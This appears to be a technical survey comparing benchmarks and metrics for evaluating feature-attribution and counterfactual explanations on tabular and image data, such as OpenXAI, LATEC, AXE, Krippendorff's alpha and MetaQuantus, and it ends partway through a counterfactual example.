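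The insertion and deletion areas are even harder to interpret when the optimisation changes the model being explained. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds them to the predictor's training objective. Better areas may then mean that the new model is easier to explain, or only that it responds to blanked-out images in a way that scores well. Either way, they don't show that the explanation method would describe the original model any better.

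## Attribution methods compared on standard tabular datasets

Removal tests are easier to run on tables than on photographs because a row usually has tens of features instead of thousands of pixels, and an evaluator can change a number slightly instead of blanking it out. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) built a benchmark around such small changes, and several later studies reuse or criticize it.

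OpenXAI contains seven real datasets, each with two classes: German Credit, HELOC, Adult, Give Me Some Credit, COMPAS (criminal records of 6,172 defendants), Pima Indians Diabetes (768 patients) and the Framingham Heart Study (3,658 patients). Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network with two hidden layers. The benchmark compares six methods: gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. It also includes a control that returns random numbers.

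An eighth dataset is synthetic. Its rows form clusters, and each cluster has its own relevant features and weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model must rely on those features. The proof doesn't cover the benchmark's logistic regression, which uses a single set of weights for all clusters. Its accuracy is 82%, compared with 90% for the neural network.

### Prediction gaps, coefficients and relative stability

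The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the score when the evaluator adds random noise to the *k* features with the largest attributions. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average with noise added to all the other features instead. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues scale the features from 0 to 1, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, make 100 noisy copies of each row and combine the results for every possible *k*.

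For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues also treat the model's coefficients as the correct attribution. Six measures compare an explanation with the coefficients. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that the two have in common, and rank correlation compares how they order the features. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) had already used prediction gaps and coefficients to test whether explanations are less faithful for some groups of people. In the Adult data, Agarwal and colleagues found that PGU differed most noticeably between men and women for SHAP and gradient times input.

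Relative input stability (RIS) divides the relative change in the attribution *φ* by the relative change in the input, and takes the largest value over nearby inputs *x*′ with the same predicted class:

RIS = max [ (‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*φ*(*x*)‖) ÷ (‖*x* − *x*′‖ / ‖*x*‖) ].

Lower values are better. Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in the network's hidden activations (RRS) or in its output probabilities (ROS).

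The table gives part of the results for the logistic regression on HELOC.

| Method | Rank correlation with coefficients (higher is better) | Feature agreement (higher) | PGI (higher) | PGU (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
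| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

Gradients and SmoothGrad necessarily get perfect scores on this test because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients times a positive number. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies the average derivative by each feature's distance from the baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues switched that multiplication off, so it also returns the coefficients times a positive number and scores perfectly. SHAP values still depend on the distance because SHAP explains why a row's score differs from a reference.

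PGI and PGU favour the same methods. In the invented credit model, the gradient's top two features are inquiries and new accounts, while SHAP's are inquiries and account age. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one unit changes the logit by an average of 0.40 for the gradient's pair and 0.36 for SHAP's. The gradient scores higher because equal noise in every feature tests the size of the weights. SHAP's low scores on HELOC therefore don't show that its values are wrong.

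The order was similar for the neural networks. On the diabetes data, gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients all had a PGI of 0.074, compared with 0.056 for SHAP and 0.034 for random numbers. Averaged over all datasets and models, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME scored best on PGI, and Integrated Gradients matched them on PGU.

Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for logistic regression, with an average RIS of 1.95 on a logarithmic scale, where lower is more stable. Gradients scored 3.16 and gradient times input scored 3.37. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad scored roughly between 10 and 15, similar to the random control. These three methods use random sampling, and the evaluator moves each input by only about 0.00001. Dividing by such a small distance greatly magnifies sampling noise, so RIS may mainly separate methods that sample from methods that don't. On the Framingham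 network, LIME scored 26.6, far worse than the random control's 11.8, possibly because the formula also divides by the size of the attribution, which can be close to zero for some rows.

### Objections to fixed answers and small noise

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that the coefficients give every row the same correct answer, although a local explanation should depend on the row. They also point out that agreement measures based on rank and sign can't distinguish a model with coefficients 0.99 and 0.01 from one with 0.99 and 0.98. The first objection is weaker than the second, because a small change to a feature has the same effect in every row of a linear model, so a single answer is right for someone who asks about small changes.

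One objection to PGI is that it makes nearly the same assumptions as the methods it tests. LIME and PGI, for example, both depend on how the model's output changes when noise is added to the input. PGI also depends on the width of the noise. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ is above zero and ignores *x*₂. At the point (2, 2), small noise never changes the output, so PGI is zero whichever feature the explanation names. Wider noise fixes this but produces inputs unlike the data. OpenXAI's models are less affected because their probabilities vary smoothly, but models built from decision trees have flat regions like this one.

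Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that uses only real rows. For each row, it takes the *n* features with the largest attributions, finds the *k* other rows most similar in those features, and uses the model's outputs on those rows to predict its output on the original row. The score is the share of rows for which this prediction is correct.

PGI, PGU and AXE were tested on models designed to fool LIME or SHAP. Each model uses sex or race to classify real cases but a harmless "foil" feature to classify artificial inputs like those LIME or SHAP generates. A good measure should give a higher score to an explanation that names the protected feature than to one that names the foil. In ten such tests on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset about crime in US communities, PGI failed three times, PGU seven times and AXE never. On one German Credit model, PGI scored the explanation naming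 the foil 0.148 and the one naming sex 0.032, while AXE scored them 0.680 and 1.000.

The failures are a serious problem for an auditor, who cares about real applicants. But a deceptive model may respond to the foil on noisy inputs, so PGI can accurately measure behaviour that doesn't matter to the auditor. AXE, by contrast, can reward an explanation that names a feature the model ignores. This would happen if *x*₁ and *x*₂ were almost identical in the data, because neighbours chosen by *x*₂ would then predict the output very well. The deceptive models are a favourable test for AXE because the protected feature alone determines their decisions on real rows.

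### Three methods on 32 datasets

OpenXAI has no tree-based models, which are common in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) includes the tree-based models random forests and XGBoost, along with logistic regression. It uses 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection. The datasets have 748 to 76,000 rows, 4 to 1,776 features and two to eight classes.

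The comparison covered LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. LIME used 200 noisy copies of each row and a narrow kernel (width 0.1), so copies far from the original row had little weight. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to copies with some features masked, also used 200 copies. Feature ablation, which is occlusion applied to tables, used each feature's mean as the baseline value.

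Five metrics, computed with a software library called Quantus, scored each explanation:

- Faithfulness Estimate measures how well the attributions match the changes in the score when the evaluator perturbs the features. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- Selectivity replaces features with a baseline value in order of attribution, as a deletion curve does for pixels. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.
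- Average Sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation over 20 slightly perturbed copies of the row, with perturbations between 0.01 and 0.05. It has no upper limit, and lower is better.
- Max Sensitivity is the largest such change, so it captures the worst case.
- Complexity is the entropy of the attribution, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total attribution. It runs from 0, when one feature has everything, to ln *d*, when *d* features have equal shares. Lower is better.

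The refused credit applicant's attributions are +1.6, +0.4 and −0.3, so their shares of the total absolute attribution are 70%, 17% and 13%. The complexity, which is the entropy of these shares, is 0.82 out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Pereira and colleagues took up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. They grouped the results into ten bins by the model's F1 score on the test data, from 50% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest bin averages for the rows that all three models got right. Pereira and colleagues print Faithfulness Estimate with its sign reversed, but the table uses the usual sign.

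| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average Sensitivity (lower) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Max Sensitivity (lower) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity (lower) | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

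Feature ablation's lead on Faithfulness Estimate is weak evidence in its favour, because the method and the metric do almost the same thing. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Selectivity as a fairer comparison. But Selectivity hardly separates the methods, whose averages never differ by more than about 0.04 within a bin. Without a random control like OpenXAI's, a reader can't tell whether all three rankings are good or the metric doesn't detect differences.

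LIME was the most stable method in the worst case and the least faithful. Feature ablation was often stable but had extreme exceptions, with a Max Sensitivity of 72.6 among the rows that every model got wrong. For models with an F1 score above 95%, LIME's average Max Sensitivity (0.34) is lower than its Average Sensitivity (0.37). A maximum can't be smaller than the mean of the same numbers, so the two calculations must have differed.

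#### Dataset or predictive performance

Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on how well the model predicts. They found only a weak relationship between F1 and the explanation metrics, and it was sometimes the opposite of what would be expected. For example, Kernel SHAP's Average Sensitivity rose from 1.05 in the lowest F1 bin to 1.40 in the highest. The number of features had a correlation of 0.71 with the Complexity metric, and correlations they describe as weak to moderate with Average Sensitivity and faithfulness.

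The 0.71 is partly a result of the formula. Equal attributions give a complexity of 1.39 with four features and 4.61 with a hundred, so tables with more features can reach higher values even if the method works equally well on them. Dividing complexity by the natural log of the number of features would have removed this effect.

LIME and Kernel SHAP may also get worse on wide tables because the number of samples is fixed. Two hundred samples are plenty for estimating four coefficients, but they can't determine 1,776. An evaluator could provide more. OpenXAI used 1,000 samples for LIME and 500 for SHAP.

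The comparison of F1 bins can't separate the effect of model performance from that of dataset complexity, because models in the top and bottom bins usually have different datasets. Training good and bad models on the same dataset would be a better test. The comparison of correct and incorrect predictions is closer to that test, because both groups come from the same datasets. Differences were generally small for Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, while LIME's faithfulness was lower for incorrect predictions in eight of the ten bins. The study gives good reason not to assume that an accurate model has reliable explanations. Its evidence that dataset complexity is the main cause is much weaker, since it relates only one aspect of complexity, the number of features, to the metrics.

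### Correlated columns, split categories and borrowed metrics

When columns are correlated, a model may rely on different features from those that determine the labels. Setting the model's weights by hand avoids this problem. Changing one correlated column alone can also create an impossible row. For example, the Adult dataset records education both as a category and as a number. If an evaluator replaces the number with its average but leaves the category at "Doctorate", the row describes a person who can't exist, and the model's output for it is little evidence of how the model behaves on real people.

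Categorical features cause a similar problem. Most models need numbers, so evaluators usually one-hot encode these features, giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column for the row's category and a 0 in the others. This expands German Credit from 20 features to 60. If housing becomes the columns "owns", "rents" and "lives rent-free", setting a tenant's "rents" column to 0 describes someone with no housing status. Replacing it with the column's mean gives a fraction such as 0.18, although a real applicant either rents or doesn't. OpenXAI flips discrete values at random instead of adding noise to them, but independent flips could give one applicant two housing statuses.

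An evaluator can avoid these cases by treating the three columns as one feature and switching them together to another real category. This also makes complexity easier to interpret, because one-hot encoding otherwise spreads a single fact over several columns and raises the maximum entropy.

Evaluators also have to choose a baseline value, and the right choice isn't obvious. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark of attribution methods on tables, lists constants such as zero, the mean and the median, as well as values from other rows, such as one with a different label or the most distant one in the dataset. It uses zero because that tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero. This reason doesn't apply to XGBoost, the other model in the benchmark, which compares features with thresholds instead of multiplying them by weights. Scaling also matters, because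 zero is a feature's smallest value if the features run from 0 to 1, and its average if the evaluator has standardised them.

Some metrics used on tabular data were designed for images or text. Quantus implements Selectivity for images, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row into an image-like array with each feature as a pixel. The metric can then be computed, but neighbouring columns have no special relationship, so the reasons for removing patches of neighbouring pixels don't apply. Sithakoul and colleagues left out computer vision metrics for this reason and adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency from text.

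Papers can also give a familiar metric name to an unfamiliar formula. *XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the average of each feature's absolute attribution times the change in the output when that feature changes. Multiplying every attribution by ten therefore improves the score tenfold. The paper defines monotonicity as the share of pairs of neighbouring columns whose attributions have the same sign. This score doesn't use the model's output, and it depends on the order of the columns. For the credit applicant it is 0.5, and swapping the last two columns lowers it to 0.

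### Evaluations for regression

A regression output usually has a unit, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) argues that attributions should keep that unit and that users should choose the reference value deliberately. If a model predicts 40 megapascals for a concrete mix and the reference is 35, the attributions should add up to +5 megapascals and explain why the mix is stronger than the reference. If the reference is instead a required strength of 50, they should add up to −10 and explain why the mix falls short. The paper therefore prefers methods whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, to plain gradients.

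Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are hard to apply to regressors, which have no class probability and whose predictions may rise or fall. As Shanklin and colleagues note, PGI and PGU avoid this problem by using absolute changes. Sithakoul and colleagues adapt comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other metrics by taking the absolute change in the prediction. They also rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. Otherwise, a feature that strongly lowers a predicted price would rank below features with almost no effect.

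Comprehensiveness based on absolute changes can give a correct explanation a low score when the features' effects cancel. Suppose cement adds 8 megapascals to a prediction and water subtracts 8. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so an explanation that correctly names them has a comprehensiveness of zero. Infidelity handles this case better when the attributions keep their signs, because the expected change is then 8 − 8 = 0, which matches the actual change.

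Sithakoul and colleagues tested neural networks and XGBoost on about 50 datasets, rescaling regression targets to run from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a neural network on Diamonds, a regression dataset with 43,152 rows and nine features. Shapley value sampling estimates SHAP values from random feature orders, and DeepLift compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Infidelity (lower) | Sensitivity × 100 (lower) |
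|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.884 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| DeepLift | 0.784 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.073 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.773 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| Gradients | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.033 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.110 means the prediction moved by 11% of the target's range on average. The differences between the better methods are small. Infidelity barely distinguishes any of them, possibly because Sithakoul and colleagues discard the signs of the attributions for regression. If they did so for infidelity too, every feature that lowers the price would count as raising it.

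Gradients come last on three of the five measures here, and Shapley value sampling comes first or ties for first on the same three. In OpenXAI, gradients were among the leaders and SHAP scored close to random numbers. The two benchmarks use different data and models, and they also alter the inputs differently. OpenXAI adds small amounts of noise, which suits gradients, while Sithakoul and colleagues replace whole values with zero, which suits methods that measure the distance from a baseline. SHAP also led on these three measures across their full set of datasets, most of which have no counterpart in OpenXAI.

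Few evaluations use regression data. Sithakoul and colleagues compared five earlier libraries and found that OpenXAI and Quantus support only classification. Captum and AIX360 support regression but provide no benchmark results. The fifth library, XAI-Bench, includes regression tasks on artificial wine and forest-fire data. Pereira and colleagues used only classification data. Sithakoul and colleagues give detailed figures for only one regression dataset, and their counts of how often each method came first combine regression with classification. They also excluded ten regression datasets on which the models explained less than 30% of the variance in the target, so their results don't cover poor regression models.

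## Attribution methods on standard image datasets, and tests of the metrics

Two tabular benchmarks ranked gradients and SHAP in opposite orders, partly because they altered the inputs in different ways. The largest image benchmarks use many metrics so that no single way of altering the inputs decides the result. Evaluators then have to combine conflicting rankings and check whether each metric gives repeatable results.

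### How LATEC compares 17 methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Its image part uses ImageNet, a set of retinal scans and a set of aerial scenes, with three networks: ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0 (another convolutional network) and DeiT, a vision transformer. Fourteen methods run on every network, while three that use attention weights run only on the transformer. This gives 3 × (14 + 14 + 17) × 20 = 2,700 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric. Three-dimensional medical scans add another 2,700, and point clouds, for which the benchmark leaves out three methods, add 2,160, for a total of 7,560. Klein and colleagues published 378,000 scores, an average of 50 per combination.

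Eleven of the metrics concern faithfulness, six concern stability (which Klein and colleagues call robustness) and three concern complexity. The ranking for each type of input has four steps:

1. For each metric, dataset and network, standardise the scores and take each method's median over the inputs.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks.
3. Rank the methods on each metric by this average.
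4. For each method, report the mean, median and standard deviation of its ranks over the metrics for one property.

The medians limit the influence of a few extreme scores, and the ranks make metrics with different units comparable. The standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree about a method. The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. LRP Attention combines LRP with a transformer's attention weights.

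| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity | Mean of all 11 ranks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| LRP | 11 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

If every metric ranked the 17 methods at random, the standard deviation of a method's ranks would be about 4.9. LRP Attention's ranks vary even more than that, so its mean rank of 7.5 does little to predict its rank on any one metric.

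Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. They did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT.

M4 (2023) is another faithfulness benchmark and covers image and text models. Many image studies rely on Quantus, the software library that Pereira and colleagues used for tabular data. It provides ready-made metrics with default settings.

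### Which findings held across settings

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice. It resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines drawn from the data. On images, it has the best mean rank for stability (4.2) and ranks well for faithfulness, though behind DeepSHAP.

Expected Gradients' mean rank of 4.2 depends partly on which metrics the benchmark includes. The method comes first on RIS, ROS and RRS, which are three versions of one formula, and sixth, seventh and ninth on the other three stability metrics. If the three versions count as a single metric, its mean rank becomes 5.75, which is still the best.

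The same recount weakens the finding that attention methods are more stable than attribution methods. On images, the mean ranks of the three attention methods change from 6.5 to 8.75, from 7.0 to 8.0, and from 8.2 to 10.25, which puts them close to the middle rank of 9.

Expected Gradients also did less well on point clouds, where its mean ranks among 14 methods were 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for stability. LIME had the best mean faithfulness rank on point clouds, although it was near the bottom on images.

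For a given type of input, the methods' rankings changed little between datasets or networks. The main exceptions were LRP, which needs different rules for transformers, and GradCAM and its relatives, which depend on what the network's last layers represent. SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, although variants of SmoothGrad had done far better than plain gradients in the ROAR test.

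The three complexity metrics gave similar rankings for almost every method. LRP's heatmaps of scattered pixels ranked as the simplest, while GradCAM's compact regions ranked 12th. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels form a connected region, and a shared assumption like this can produce close agreement. Klein and colleagues doubt that these rankings match what people find easy to understand.

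### Newer kinds of vision transformer

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use some form of attention. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, each with an outline of the object.

One measure, the pointing game, is the share of photographs in which the heatmap's highest point lies in a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point succeeds 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the heatmap that lies inside the object's exact outline. The table compares GradCAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary across noisy copies of the input. Swin-B computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, a form that needs less computation.

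| Network | GradCAM, pointing game | VarGrad, pointing game | GradCAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random heatmap | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

GradCAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B even though about half of its heatmap lies outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, the heatmap's highest point scores worse than a random point.

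The rank correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings of attribution methods averaged 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. This does not necessarily contradict the stable rankings in LATEC, which has no metrics of this kind and also found that GradCAM's rank depends on the network. The pointing game measures overlap with an object, which is weak evidence of faithfulness, so the low correlation does not show that faithfulness rankings fail to transfer.

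The study's results for faithfulness correlation show how noisy a metric can be. For each photograph, the evaluator removed 224 of the 50,176 pixels at random, repeated this 20 times, and calculated the correlation from the 20 results. The standard deviation of these correlations across photographs was 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations between unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so chance alone could explain nearly all the variation.

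Averages over 1,000 photographs should vary much less, with a standard error of about 0.007, but the averages for different methods and networks ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. Either some methods do better on particular networks, or the averages contain some other error, perhaps from using a single random seed. Nishankar and colleagues found no consistent ranking across the eight networks (*p* = 0.57) and conclude that the metric, with these settings, can't distinguish the methods. However, their test would miss real differences between methods that reverse from one network to another.

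### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods. They measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic used in psychology. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, report that this earlier study found very inconsistent rankings, and they reuse its approach. The formula is

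*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Suppose one metric ranks three methods on three images:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The disagreement between two ranks is their squared difference. A has the same rank on all three images, so its squared differences are all 0. For B, the three pairs of images have squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, and the same is true for C. The average over all nine comparisons is *D*ₒ = 4/9 = 0.44. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference over all 36 pairs of ranks in the table, regardless of method, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70.

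If image 2 instead ranked the methods B, C, A and image 3 ranked them C, A, B, each method would come first once, second once and third once. *D*ₒ would then be 2 and alpha would be −0.33, which is worse than chance. The same calculation measures agreement between metrics if the rows are three metrics instead of three images.

Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise alpha by changing how they trained the network. They used ResNet-50, 12 explanation methods, eight metrics and five datasets, with 100 to 200 test images from each. For some networks, they added masked images like those the metrics create, or images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network, to the training data. They trained others with focal loss, an objective that discourages overconfidence.

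With ordinary training, alpha on a dataset of cars was 0.07 for a metric that masks the important regions and 0.61 for one that masks the unimportant regions. Training with masked images and focal loss raised alpha to 0.36 for the first metric but lowered it to 0.50 for the second. Combining all three changes raised alpha the most, by an average of 0.08 across datasets and metrics.

These gains are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Gomez and Mouchère drew 5,000 random resamples of the images for each network and tested the difference between two networks as if each resample were a separate observation. An evaluator can make almost any difference significant this way by drawing more resamples. The new training also changes the network, a drawback it shares with F-Fidelity. A high alpha is not evidence of faithfulness, because a metric that always ranked the method with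 the smallest heatmaps first could reach an alpha of 1.

### MetaQuantus

Another way to test a metric is to disturb the model or its input and see whether the metric responds as it should. This is the idea behind MetaQuantus, a framework that Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied to satellite images. It has five steps:

1. Compute the metric for several explanation methods on a set of images.
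2. Add slight noise to the images or to the network's weights, too little to change the predicted class, and recompute the explanations and the metric.
3. Repeat this with enough noise to change the predicted class.
4. Compare the results with the original ones. After slight noise, the scores should have a similar distribution and the methods should keep their order. After strong noise, the distribution should change and the scores should be worse than before.
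5. Rate the metric from 0 to 1 on each of these four requirements and average the ratings.

A metric that always returned the same number would fully meet both requirements for slight noise and fail both for strong noise, so it would score about 0.5. Results only slightly above 0.5 are therefore poor.

The requirement that scores get worse after strong noise is also questionable. If the evaluator judges each new explanation against the disturbed model, a method may explain that model just as well as the original. In that case, a good faithfulness metric should not give the new explanation a lower score.

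### A test on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues tested ten metrics on three datasets of satellite images. The local Lipschitz estimate, a stability metric, was the most reliable, with a score of 0.79. The two faithfulness metrics, IROF and Faithfulness Estimate, scored 0.60 and 0.56, and two metrics of overlap with the correct region scored 0.52 and 0.51.

Overlap metrics score low because a forest can fill an entire satellite image, so any heatmap lies inside the forest and gets full marks. Large uniform areas also make faithfulness metrics less reliable, because a field still looks like farmland when part of it is missing. In one image, a black patch over part of a field raised the predicted probability of farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. IROF became more reliable when the evaluator replaced regions with the mean value instead of black and removed the least important regions first. On one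 dataset, its reliability score rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

Some of the detailed results are hard to interpret because Klotz and colleagues read the ratings for one requirement, the change in distribution after strong noise, in contradictory ways. They take a low rating as a sign that an overlap metric failed to react, but a high rating as a sign that a faithfulness metric failed to react.

The study does not compare its ranking of explanation methods with one for everyday photographs, so it only indirectly tests whether rankings transfer. But the IROF scores (higher is better) show that rankings may not transfer even between satellite datasets.

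| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GradCAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Random heatmap | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Occlusion is the worst of the five methods on BigEarthNet and the best on DeepGlobe, and the rest of the ranking is almost reversed too. But the five methods differ by only 0.03 on DeepGlobe, and the study gives no uncertainty intervals, so part of the reversal may be noise. The study also used different networks for the two datasets, and their images have different numbers of colour and infrared bands.

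### Noise or different quantities

Two metrics may disagree because they accurately measure different quantities, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do in the max example, or because one or both are noisy. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by running each metric twice on the same images with different random seeds and correlating the scores from the two runs.

Suppose each metric has a correlation of 0.5 with itself when the measurement is repeated. Even if both metrics measured the same quantity, the correlation between them should not exceed about √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so an observed correlation of 0.45 would not be evidence that they measure different things. If each metric had a correlation of 0.9 with itself but only 0.2 with the other, noise could not explain the low correlation between them.

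Taking more measurements is another check, because it reduces noise but not real differences. For faithfulness correlation, using 500 random removals per photograph instead of 20 would reduce the standard deviation due to chance from 0.23 to about 0.04.

Disagreement between images needs the same check. If each image keeps its own ranking when the evaluator repeats the test, the disagreement isn't random. For instance, the network may recognise some classes by colour and others by outline, and different explanation methods may capture each best. The evaluator should then report rankings by class. A single alpha can't distinguish consistent disagreement from random variation, because it is calculated from one ranking per image. The standard deviations in LATEC have a similar limit, since they use one rank per metric.

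If two metrics are repeatable but give conflicting results, testing them on more images won't show which is better. The evaluator has to decide what each one measures, or test both on a network for which the correct attributions are known.

### What a new comparison should report

A comparison should state how many images it used for each dataset, network and method, and how many of them gave no usable heatmap. On one transformer, Nishankar and colleagues found that GradCAM++ failed on 78 of 100 images. The number of images needed depends on the methods. Gomez and Mouchère estimated what share of their test set would be enough to find the same best method with 95% probability. With ordinary training, it was 26% for gradient methods and 81% for ScoreCAM, RISE and SmoothGrad as a group.

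The comparison should also give intervals for the differences between methods. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) provide a good example in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. They compared four gradient methods with versions that use a modified backward pass, which they call a pullback. They computed the difference between the two versions on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, resampled the images 10,000 times, and reported a 95% interval for the average difference. Across three networks and five metrics, their pullback version scored better in 46 of 60 comparisons and the gradient version in seven, while the other seven were inconclusive.

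Such intervals describe uncertainty about the images and don't show that a result will hold for another network. Nishankar and colleagues had only eight networks, so their follow-up test could detect only differences of more than 5.34 places in a ranking of 11 methods.

The mean can also mislead when a few scores are extreme. For GradCAM++ on ViT-B/16, Max Sensitivity had a mean of 18.1, a median of 2.0 and a largest value of 523. Reporting the median as well would make the skew visible.

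Papers need to report metric settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For plain gradients on ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues found an average faithfulness correlation of 0.241, while Nishankar and colleagues found −0.006. Both used Quantus and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. But Satkiewicz and colleagues removed patches, whereas Nishankar and colleagues removed scattered pixels and discarded the signs of the attributions.

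Finally, every metric needs a random control. In the satellite study, random heatmaps scored 0.96 to 0.98 on Random Logit, better than all five explanation methods on every dataset. Random Logit gives higher scores to heatmaps that differ between classes, and two random heatmaps almost always differ. Random heatmaps also had the best average sensitivity on two of the three datasets, although Klotz and colleagues had found average sensitivity to be among the most reliable metrics.

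## Counterfactual explanations compared on tabular data

Checking whether a counterfactual is valid takes only one run of the model, but many counterfactuals are usually valid for the same input. Comparisons therefore focus mostly on which valid counterfactual is best, and the common measures of quality often rank different ones highest.

### One applicant and two counterfactuals

Suppose a lender's model uses savings (*x*₁), income (*x*₂) and time at the current address (*x*₃), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It approves an applicant when *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1. One applicant has the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.30), so her *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 0.70 and the model refuses her. Candidate A, (0.50, 0.50, 0.30), raises only her savings. Candidate B, (0.35, 0.65, 0.30), raises her savings and her income. Both bring *x*₁ + *x*₂ to 1, so both are valid.

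| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute change | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| Straight-line distance | 0.30 | 0.21 | B |
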